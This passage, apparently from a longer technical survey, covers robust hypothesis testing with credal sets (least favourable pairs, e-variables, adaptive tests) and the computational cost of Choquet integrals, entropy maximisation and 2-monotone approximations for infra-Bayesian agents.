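A least favourable pair makes Q₀ the worst case for a whole chain of rejection regions, a property that characterises 2-monotone capacities. This suggests a converse to the theorem, and a partial one holds. If K₀ is the core of its lower probability on a finite set, and has a least favourable pair against every single distribution outside it, then its lower probability is 2-monotone. *Binary Experiments, Minimax Tests and 2-Alternating Capacities* (Bednarski, 1982) gives a related characterisation in terms of binary experiments, which are pairs of distributions. Two sets generated by 2-alternating capacities always have a least informative binary experiment, and the existence of such experiments is sufficient for a set to come from a 2-alternating capacity.

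Augustin argues that many people misread the converse as ruling out any theory beyond 2-monotone sets. The converse assumes that a least favourable pair exists for every alternative, but a given test has only one alternative. Suppose K₀ contains the normal distributions with variance 1 and mean between −1 and 0, together with their mixtures, and K₁ is the same with means between 1 and 2. The likelihood ratio between two such normal distributions increases with the observation, so those with means 0 and 1 form a least favourable pair. Augustin notes that sets built from parametric families in this way are usually not 2-monotone.

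He also adds contamination to such sets in two steps. He first finds the least favourable pair for the uncontaminated sets, then finds Huber's pair for the contamination sets around its two members. Under his conditions, this second pair is least favourable for the whole problem. When no pair is least favourable at every level, there is often still one for the chosen α, which he calls locally least favourable, and it is enough to construct the minimax test at that level.

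Outside the 2-monotone class, minimising a divergence does not always give a least favourable pair. *Finite Sample Bounds for Composite Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cites an example by Gül of a pair that is optimal for every Rényi divergence of order between 0 and 1 but is not least favourable at finite sample sizes.

Sun and Ji (2019), in *The Neyman-Pearson lemma for convex expectations*, go beyond credal sets. A convex expectation has the form

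ρ(f) = sup over P of E_P(f) − ρ*(P),

where ρ*(P) is a penalty for using P. With the signs reversed, −ρ(−f) is the infimum of E_P(f) + ρ*(P). If ρ(0) = 0, this is a C-additive infradistribution, with the penalty in the role of b. Sun and Ji assume that all the distributions have densities with respect to a fixed measure, along with some continuity conditions. They prove that the optimal test at a given level is again a Neyman–Pearson test between two distributions. So a pair of representatives can exist even when no capacity represents the belief, although this theorem doesn't provide one pair for all levels.

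### An adversary who remembers

The test becomes useful with many observations, but the joint credal set may not be 2-monotone. Suppose Murphy picks the distribution of each observation from the same credal set after seeing all the earlier ones. The joint belief is then a multi-stage product, and in the contamination example it fails to be 2-monotone even for two observations. Under K₀, let E be the event that the second outcome is a. Let F be the event that either the first outcome is a or b and the second is a, or the first is c and the second isn't a. Working backwards from the second observation gives lower probabilities of 0.54 for E and 0.5058 for F, which add up to 1.0458. The lower probabilities of their union and intersection are 0.5814 and 0.4374, which add up to 1.0188, but 2-monotonicity requires this sum to be at least 1.0458.

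The Huber–Strassen theorem therefore doesn't apply to the joint sets, but the product pair (Q₀ⁿ, Q₁ⁿ) is still least favourable. Its likelihood ratio is the product

Tₙ = π(x₁)·π(x₂)·…·π(xₙ).

Fix a threshold t. Let gₖ(s) be the probability that Tₙ exceeds t if the product is s after k observations and the remaining observations come from Q₀. The proof works backwards from the last observation.

1. gₙ(s) is 1 if s > t and 0 otherwise, so it never decreases as s grows. The same is true of every earlier gₖ, because starting from a larger s makes every possible final product at least as large.
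2. Suppose the product is s before observation k and Murphy will use Q₀ afterwards. His chance of ending above t is the expected value of gₖ(s·π(xₖ)). This is a non-decreasing function of π(xₖ), so no member of K₀ gives it a higher expected value than Q₀ does.
3. Q₀ is therefore Murphy's best choice for the last observation, whatever came before. Given this, it is also his best choice for the second-last one, and so on back to the first.

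The largest probability of Tₙ > t is thus Q₀ⁿ(Tₙ > t), and Murphy gains nothing by remembering past observations. Reversing the inequalities proves the corresponding result for Q₁ and K₁. The argument needs only a least favourable pair for each observation, so the credal sets may change over time on a fixed schedule. Augustin's product theorem covers the simpler case in which Murphy chooses the distributions independently of the data.

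In the example, consider the test that rejects K₀ when Tₙ > 1. By Markov's inequality applied to √Tₙ and to its reciprocal, both worst-case error probabilities are at most

(0.27 + 2√(0.54 × 0.19))ⁿ ≈ 0.911ⁿ.

After 50 observations, both are below 1%.

For belief functions, the product pair remains least favourable even against a stronger Murphy. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (Kaido and Zhang, 2019) studies repeated experiments, such as market-entry games with several equilibria, in which the random sets are independent but the choice of outcome within each may depend on all the others in any way. Murphy's best way to raise Tₙ is to pick the outcome with the highest π in each focal set, so knowing the other sets doesn't help him. In the paper's simulations, a test calibrated for independent choices can reject far too often when a common shock drives the choices,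 while the robust test keeps its level.

The result for products can fail if the credal sets depend on the past. Suppose Murphy openly picks one of two coins, u or w, and then tosses it. Under the first hypothesis, u always lands tails and w is fair. Under the second, u is fair and w always lands heads. If the two kinds of error count equally, testing is hardest when Murphy picks u with probability 1/3 under the first hypothesis and 2/3 under the second. If false rejections count double, it is hardest when he always picks w under both hypotheses. No pair is hardest for both weightings, so no least favourable pair exists, even though each stage on its own is a belief function.

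### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Newer tests measure evidence by betting, which lets the tester stop at any time. An e-variable for K₀ is a non-negative function of the outcome whose expected value is at most 1 under every member of K₀. One can read it as the payoff of a $1 bet against K₀ that isn't favourable if K₀ is true. If a tester starts with $1 and reinvests everything, their wealth is the product of the payoffs. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α if K₀ is true, even if the member of K₀ that generates each outcome depends on past outcomes. Rejecting K₀ when the wealth reaches $20 therefore gives a test of level 0.05.

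The likelihood ratio π of a least favourable pair is an e-variable for K₀, since its expected value over K₀ is highest at Q₀, where it is 1. Its worst-case growth rate over K₁ is also the highest of any e-variable for K₀. This is because the expected value of ln π over K₁ is lowest at Q₁, where it equals KL(Q₁‖Q₀), and no e-variable for K₀ has a greater expected logarithm at Q₁. *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026) describes the same link between least favourable pairs and log-optimal e-variables.

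In the contamination example, the guaranteed growth is 0.35 × ln 2.84 ≈ 0.366 per observation, compared with 0.896 for P₀ and P₁ without contamination. Reaching $20 takes roughly 8 observations instead of 3 or 4.

Saha and Ramdas also use Huber's contamination ratio for total-variation balls. To keep it an e-variable, they divide it by the sum of its expected value under P₀ and ε times the distance between the two clipping limits. They prove that the test keeps its level against contamination that adapts to the data, and that its growth rate approaches the ordinary optimum as ε goes to 0. They leave open whether it is optimal for a fixed ε. In the example with balls of radius 0.1, the divisor is 1.044 and the guaranteed growth is 0.270, slightly less than the optimal 0.275 that the least favourable pair for the balls achieves.

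A test designed for the worst case takes more observations than necessary when the data are easier to tell from the null. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, test a total-variation ball of radius 0.05 around the uniform distribution on four outcomes against a ball of the same size around (0.37, 0.13, 0.25, 0.25). The least favourable ratio for this pair is (1.067, 0.9, 1, 1), which guarantees a growth of only 0.0017 per observation. The data come from (0.37, 0.08, 0.30, 0.25), which is on the edge of the alternative ball but much easier to tell from the null. The table gives mean stopping times at level 0.05 in 10,000 simulations.

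| Test | Mean number of observations |
|---|---|
| Least favourable pair | 195.3 |
| Adaptive test | 98.1 |
| Test that knows the true distribution | 52.7 |

The adaptive test estimates the true distribution from past data, finds the member of the null ball closest to the estimate in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and bets with the likelihood ratio of the two. This ratio is again clipped. The test doesn't need a separate alternative set, and its long-run growth rate matches that of a tester who knows the true distribution. It outperforms the test based on the least favourable pair only when the data are easier than the worst case, since no test can guarantee faster growth over the whole alternative than that one.

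### What a learner can use

These results let an infra-Bayesian agent reject a hypothesis with a known risk of error, even if Murphy sees the whole history. The test also suits agents with little memory. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes that a finite-memory test designed for a least favourable pair performs at least as well against every other pair from the two sets.

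The likelihood ratio of the pair differs from the factor by which an infra-Bayesian update changes the odds between hypotheses. After outcome c in the contamination example, an update with g = 0 multiplies the odds for K₁ by the ratio of the lower probabilities, 0.54/0.09 = 6. With g = 1, the factor is the ratio of the upper probabilities, 0.64/0.19 ≈ 3.37. The test instead divides the lower probability under K₁ by the upper probability under K₀, which gives 0.54/0.19 ≈ 2.84. The update is designed to preserve the agent's plan, so an agent that wants error guarantees has to keep track of the test separately.

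If K₀ and K₁ share a distribution, Murphy can use it forever under either hypothesis, so, as Kaido and Zhang point out, no test at level α can guarantee a power above α. For example, a coin with a chance of heads in [0.4, 0.6] may never become distinguishable from one with a chance in [0.5, 0.7]. Bednarski shows that the cores of two 2-monotone capacities are disjoint exactly when some event's upper probability under one is less than its lower probability under the other.

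Actions make testing harder still because they affect what the agent observes. Suppose two hypotheses agree that arm 1 of a bandit succeeds with a probability in [0.5, 0.6], but one puts arm 2's probability in [0.1, 0.2] and the other puts it in [0.8, 0.9]. Pulling arm 1 never distinguishes them. The least favourable probabilities for arm 2 are 0.2 and 0.8, so each success there multiplies the evidence for the second hypothesis by 4, and three successes in a row are enough to pass 20.

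If the agent chooses arms in response to the data, the credal set for the next observation depends on the past. The proof that the product pair is least favourable then no longer applies, because Murphy may prefer outcomes that steer the agent towards an uninformative arm. The bound on false rejections still holds, since each factor is an e-variable for whichever arm the agent picks. The same is true of hypotheses whose credal sets depend on the history, like the one with coins u and w.

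An agent may not need to identify the true hypothesis, because the same arm can be optimal under two hypotheses that differ in every other way. Kosoy's bandit algorithm can keep a false hypothesis without incurring regret as long as it receives the reward that hypothesis predicts. An agent that first tested which hypothesis was true could spend many rounds on arms with low rewards.

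## What the calculations cost

An agent that plans with credal sets has to compute a lower expectation for every action it considers, often under several hypotheses. How long this takes depends on how the agent stores its beliefs. Sorting the outcomes for a Choquet integral is fast, but that doesn't help much if the agent must first store a number for every event.

### Corners, capacities and masses

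An agent can store a credal set as a list of its corners. To find the lower expectation of a function f, it computes the expected value of f at each corner and takes the smallest. This works for any credal set with finitely many corners, but the core of a 2-monotone capacity on n outcomes can have as many as n! corners, which is 3,628,800 for n = 10. The core of the capacity ν(A) = (|A|/n)² has this many. Adding the outcomes one at a time gives the increments 1/n², 3/n², 5/n² and so on, which are all different, so every order of adding them gives a different corner.

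If the agent stores the capacity instead, it sorts the outcomes by f and looks up one value for each upper level set. For n = 20 this takes one sort and 20 values, including ν(X) = 1. Without sorting, the agent could solve a linear program that minimises E_P(f) subject to P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. This program has 1,048,574 such constraints, not counting those for the empty event and the certain one.

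Sorting does not reduce storage, however. An arbitrary capacity takes 2ⁿ − 2 numbers to describe (Miranda, Grabisch and Gil, 2006, *Dominance of capacities by k-additive belief functions*), which is again about a million for n = 20. The agent saves memory only if it can calculate ν(A) from a shorter description. A contamination model needs one distribution and the number ε, and probability intervals need 2n numbers. In both cases the agent can keep running totals as it moves down the sorted list, so each new value of ν takes only a few additions.

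A mass function is short if it has few focal sets. Miranda and colleagues study k-additive capacities, whose Möbius weights are 0 on every event with more than k outcomes. With n = 20, a 2-additive capacity has at most 210 nonzero weights and a 3-additive one at most 1,350. The Choquet integral is still the weighted sum of minima even if some weights are negative, because it is linear in the capacity. The capacity τ, for example, needs four weights.

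| What the agent stores | Size | Work for one lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Corners of a core | Up to n! distributions | One expected value per corner |
| Capacity, listed by event | 2ⁿ − 2 numbers | One sort and n values |
| Mass function | One set and one weight per focal set, up to 2ⁿ − 1 | One minimum per focal set |
| Contamination model | One distribution and ε | One expected value and one minimum |

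A list of corners is sometimes the shortest description of a credal set. The fair game with an unknown chance of a draw has two corners, and no capacity represents it. A contamination set has n corners, one for each outcome that could receive all of ε. But a pari-mutuel model that limits each of 20 outcomes to a probability of 1/10 has 184,756 corners, one for each choice of ten outcomes. Its lower expectation can be computed without listing them, as the average of the ten lowest values of f.

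### Testing whether a distribution is in the core

A distribution P is in the core of ν if P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. If ν is 2-monotone, the difference P(A) − ν(A) is a submodular function of A, so an agent can test membership by minimising it, which is a standard problem in combinatorial optimisation. P is in the core if the minimum is 0; otherwise the minimum is negative, and P violates the bound on the minimising event.

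Algorithms avoid checking every event by working with functions. For any f with values between 0 and 1,

E_P(f) − C_ν(f) = ∫₀¹ [P(f ≥ t) − ν(f ≥ t)] dt.

The left side is convex in f, so convex minimisation methods apply. If some f makes it negative, at least one upper level set of f violates its bound.

Algorithms are usually compared by how many times they evaluate ν. *Minimizing Convex Functions with Rational Minimizers* (2020) reduced this number to the order of n³. It also showed that about n² log n evaluations are enough if the rest of the computation may take exponential time. *A Faster Strongly Polynomial Time Algorithm for Submodular Function Minimization* (Ene and Nguyen, 2026) removes the need for exponential time. Its randomised algorithm finds the exact minimum with high probability, using on the order of n² log n evaluations and roughly n³ other steps. For n = 100, n² log₂ n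 is about 66,000, while there are about 10³⁰ events.

The same algorithms can find the rejection regions of the Huber–Strassen test, because these regions minimise a weighted sum of worst-case errors, which is also submodular.

Many models have faster membership tests. For a contamination set, checking that P(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P₀(x) for each outcome x is enough. For a belief function, P is in the core if each focal set's mass can be divided among its members so that each outcome x receives exactly P(x) in total. Checking this is a maximum-flow problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

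The flow method works only for belief functions. Miranda and colleagues cite a theorem by Chateauneuf and Jaffray that the core is the set of all distributions produced by sharing out the Möbius weights exactly when the capacity is a belief function. The capacity τ isn't a belief function, because it has weight 1/2 on each pair but −1/2 on the whole set. If outcome a gets the weights of {a, b} and {a, c}, and outcome b gets those of {b, c} and the whole set, the result is the distribution (1, 0, 0). This distribution is outside the core, where no outcome has a probability above 1/2.

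### Choosing between acts

An agent with a few acts to choose from can compute the Choquet integral of each. But it can sometimes do better by randomising among them, if Murphy can't see the result.

Suppose that in the Ellsberg urn a bet on red pays $100, while bets on black and yellow pay $120 each. The bet on red is worth $33.33 and the other two are worth $0 each. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between black and yellow, its expected payoff is $60 whichever of those colours is drawn. The coin toss is therefore worth ⅔ × $60 = $40.

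For a belief function, a linear program finds the best way to randomise. Let w_j be the probability of choosing act f_j, and introduce a variable v_A for each focal set A. The agent maximises

Σ m(A)·v_A

subject to v_A ≤ Σ w_j f_j(x) for every focal set A and every x in A, where the w_j are non-negative and add up to 1. Since the masses are positive, the program raises each v_A until it equals the minimum payoff on A, so the objective is the Choquet integral. The urn needs only five variables, three for the acts and two for the focal sets.

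If the Möbius weight of a set A is negative, lowering v_A raises the objective without limit, so the program has no solution. For 2-monotone capacities with negative weights, the agent can instead start with a few corners of the core and find the best mixture of acts against them. It then sorts that mixture's payoffs to find the worst corner for it in the whole core. If this corner doesn't lower the mixture's value, the mixture is optimal. Otherwise, the agent adds the corner to the list and solves again. This method may need far fewer than n! corners.

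### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution, −Σ P(x) ln P(x), measures how spread out it is. Infra-Bayesianism defines the entropy of a credal set as the highest entropy of any distribution in it. This maximum is also the expected length of a message reporting the outcome, if the agent chooses the best code and Murphy then chooses the worst distribution.

For a 2-monotone capacity, an older algorithm by Abellán and Moral finds the event A with the largest ratio ν(A)/|A|, taking the largest such event if there is a tie. It divides probability ν(A) equally among the outcomes in A, then repeats this for the remaining outcomes. For the possibility distribution with degrees 1, 0.6 and 0.2 on a, b and c, the ratio is 0.4 for both {a} and {a, b} and 1/3 for the whole set, so a and b get 0.4 each and c gets 0.2.

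Earlier authors had called this problem difficult, largely because A has to be found. Vu and colleagues show that submodular minimisation can find A in polynomial time, and they reduce the number of minimisations for the whole problem from the order of n² to the order of n. Their faster method first divides the probability equally among all outcomes. If this violates an upper bound, a minimisation finds an event that received too much, and the method then treats that event and its complement separately. In the example, an equal division gives c a probability of 1/3, but its upper probability is 0.2, so the method gives c 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 equally between a and b, which the bounds allow.

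The calculations are easier still for some special models, such as belief functions, where each minimisation becomes a maximum-flow problem. For possibility distributions whose degrees are already in order, the whole calculation takes time proportional to n. For probability intervals, one sets each probability to a common level, or to the nearest end of its interval if the level lies outside it, and chooses the level so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.6], a level of 0.3 gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). In experiments by Vu and colleagues, this method took about 0.3 seconds for ten million intervals, compared with 13 to 25 seconds for an older algorithm.

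They also test an approximate method, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step it replaces the entropy with a linear function, finds the best corner for that function by sorting, and moves part of the way towards it. The linear function also gives an upper bound on the remaining error. With 500,000 outcomes and a slightly smoothed entropy, the calculation took about 3.6 to 6.3 seconds on a laptop, depending on the capacity. The capacities were all convex distortions of a single distribution, so each value of ν was quick to compute from a formula. The calculation would be much slower for a capacity without such a formula.

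### One integral per step

A belief about a long history is usually outside the Choquet class, but an agent can still work backwards using one Choquet integral at each step. For 20 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 each time, this takes 1,048,575 integrals if the payoff can depend on the whole sequence. If the payoff depends only on the total number of heads, it takes 210, because histories with the same length and number of heads have the same value.

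In a decision process with 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, planning requires computing 25,000 Choquet integrals, one for each combination of state, action and step. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, every integral at a given step has the same integrand, the value of the next state, so the agent can sort the states by that value once per step and use the order for all 500 integrals. The method only works if Murphy chooses separately in each state, as in a multi-stage product.

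### An agent that stores corners

The learning agent built by Aryal and colleagues stores extreme minimal points, which are a-measures on infinite histories, so it needs a short description of each one. In a bandit problem, it stores possible success probabilities for each arm with their weights, and summarises the history by the number of pulls and rewards for each arm.

The agent builds beliefs by taking mixtures and unions of single a-measures. If two infradistributions have k₁ and k₂ extreme points, their union has at most k₁ + k₂. Their mixture can have k₁k₂, because it pairs each extreme point of one with each extreme point of the other. Mixing ten hypotheses with two extreme points each can therefore produce 1,024. The update is linear before rescaling, so it doesn't add extreme points.

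The number of focal sets grows more slowly under mixing. A mixture of ten belief functions with two focal sets each has at most 20 focal sets. But a union of belief functions usually has no mass function.

Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a single a-measure in four bandit problems, and its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent. They also tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to leave the transparent one. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this experiment tested how it handles an environment that depends on its policy, rather than how it learns.

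The earlier experiment with two interval-valued arms is weak evidence against Bayesian methods. Its Bayesian agents were certain of one corner of the box, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as the infra-Bayesian agent.

Their most informative experiment has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also sometimes gives a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky and an ordinary prior about which arm pays more. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret compares each agent with one that knows the true world.

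| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

If the trap has a 1% chance of going off, each pull of the arm with the trap adds 9.6 to expected regret, which fits the numbers in the table. In these risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled that arm once, and the badly misinformed Bayesian agent pulled it more than 60 times. In safe worlds, where each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to expected regret, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times in a typical run. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did just as well in risky worlds and much better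 in safe ones, so the infra-Bayesian agent's caution helps only if the alternative is a seriously wrong prior.

The implementation handles only finite outcomes, non-negative measures and problems without states. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states and function approximation to future work. They also note that the agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

### Where a capacity could replace the list

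Capacities suit bandits with interval-valued arms. The agent has a separate belief about each arm, so it could store one capacity per arm instead of a joint list of corners. If an arm has many possible rewards, with an interval for the probability of each, sorting the rewards also avoids listing the corners of that arm's credal set.

The trap experiment shows how unions prevent this. The agent's belief is the union of a safe hypothesis and a risky one. The hypotheses differ for a single pull of one arm only in how they divide probability between the rewards 0 and −1000, so a capacity can represent their union. For two pulls they differ on more than two outcomes, and no capacity represents the union exactly.

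Updating causes a similar problem. The off-event utility is the agent's expected return on the branches it has ruled out. These returns are rarely all 0 or all 1, so the posterior is usually not a Choquet integral. The agent can instead keep the original capacity and put the off-event values into the payoff function.

An agent can also store a union as a list of capacities and take the smallest of their Choquet integrals. These integrals all have the same integrand, so one sort is enough for the whole list. The worst case of a mixture is the average of its components' worst cases, so the agent can evaluate each component separately and average the results. This also works for lists of corners. With ten hypotheses of two points each, it takes 20 expected values instead of 1,024.

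Intersections need more work. If K₁ and K₂ are the cores of two 2-monotone capacities and have a distribution in common, linear-programming duality gives

E̲(f) = max over f₁ + f₂ = f of C₁(f₁) + C₂(f₂),

where E̲ is the lower expectation over K₁∩K₂ and C₁ and C₂ are the two Choquet integrals. For the two fair coins with an unknown relationship, let f be the number of heads and let f₁ and f₂ count the heads on each coin. Each part is worth 1/2, which gives the correct total of 1. The Choquet integral of the joint lower probability gave only 1/2. So the agent can keep the two capacities separate, but it has to search for the best way to split f.

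### Replacing a belief with a 2-monotone one

If an agent needs a single 2-monotone capacity, it can look for the closest one that adds no information. Montes, Miranda and Vicig (2018), in *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities*, formulate this as a linear program. Given a lower probability P̲, the program chooses the Möbius weights of a new capacity Q to minimise the total shortfall

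Σ [P̲(E) − Q(E)], over all events E.

The constraints require that Q be a 2-monotone capacity and that Q(E) ≤ P̲(E) for every event E, so the new core contains the original credal set. With n outcomes, there are 2ⁿ + n + 2ⁿ⁻²·n(n − 1)/2 constraints. This is 44 for n = 4 but about 51 million for n = 20, so finding the approximation can take far more computation than the sorting it makes possible.

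The linear program may have more than one solution, as the example with two coins showed. Minimising the squared shortfalls instead always gives a unique solution, which for the coins lets each one's chance of heads range from 1/4 to 3/4. Montes and colleagues still prefer the linear version because its objective is the total imprecision added. They also show that every solution of the linear program leaves the lower and upper probabilities of single outcomes unchanged, so bets on or against a single outcome keep their values.

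We can avoid the linear program by computing the increments of P̲ for every order of the outcomes and taking the lower probability of the resulting distributions, but the result isn't always 2-monotone. On four outcomes it is a 2-monotone capacity, though not always one of the best. Montes and colleagues find an example on five outcomes where it isn't 2-monotone.

Simpler families have a unique best approximation with a direct formula. For probability intervals, one keeps only the lower and upper probability of each outcome. For a pari-mutuel model one keeps only the upper probabilities, and for a contamination model only the lower ones. The contamination formula requires at least one outcome to have positive lower probability, so it doesn't apply to the coins.

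In one example with four outcomes, the lower probability of an event depends only on how many outcomes it contains: 0.1 for one, 0.4 for two and 0.6 for three. These lower probabilities are not 2-monotone, because two pairs that share an outcome have lower probabilities that add up to 0.8, while those of their union and intersection add up to only 0.7. The best 2-monotone approximation lowers the value for each pair from 0.4 to 0.35.

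| Belief | One outcome | Two outcomes | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Best 2-monotone capacity | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Best probability intervals | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Best pari-mutuel model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Best contamination model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose a maximin agent can take either a sure payment of 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 on two of the outcomes. With the original belief, the bet is worth 0.4, so the agent takes it. The agent also takes the bet with the best 2-monotone capacity. With any of the three simpler models, the bet appears to be worth only 0.2, so the agent takes the payment and gives up 0.1 in guaranteed expectation.

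Montes and colleagues also show that approximating a lower expectation by a 2-monotone one reduces to approximating its values on events. The fair game's lower probability is already 2-monotone, so the best approximation is the Choquet integral of that lower probability. This integral undervalues the game, but no other 2-monotone approximation gives a higher value.

### Distances between capacities

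One can measure how much a belief has changed by comparing Choquet integrals. Chau and colleagues define the distance between capacities ν and μ as the largest value of |C_ν(f) − C_μ(f)| over a chosen class of functions f. The distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. If the class contains all bounded continuous functions, any two different capacities are a positive distance apart.

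If the class contains only indicator functions, the distance is the largest difference between the capacities on any event. In the example with four outcomes, the best 2-monotone capacity is at distance 0.05 from the original lower probability. The intervals and the pari-mutuel model are at distance 0.2, and the contamination model is at distance 0.3.

Computing this distance directly means checking 2ⁿ events. Chau and colleagues also give a related measure of uncertainty, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of an event. This gap is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the single outcomes, a bound that needs only n numbers. The bound is the ε of the best contamination model. In the same example it is 0.6, while the true gap is 0.3. Even so, in an image-classification task with 100 classes, where checking every event is infeasible, a classifier that used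 the bound to decide when to abstain was more accurate than one that used the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set. Chau and colleagues list as a key limitation that they have no way to use samples to estimate their distances.

The distance also compares only capacities, so it doesn't measure the information lost when a lower probability replaces a credal set. The credal set for the fair game and the core of its lower probability are at distance 0, although they give the game different values. Infra-Bayesianism has a similar distance that compares the functionals h themselves, and it is positive for these two sets.
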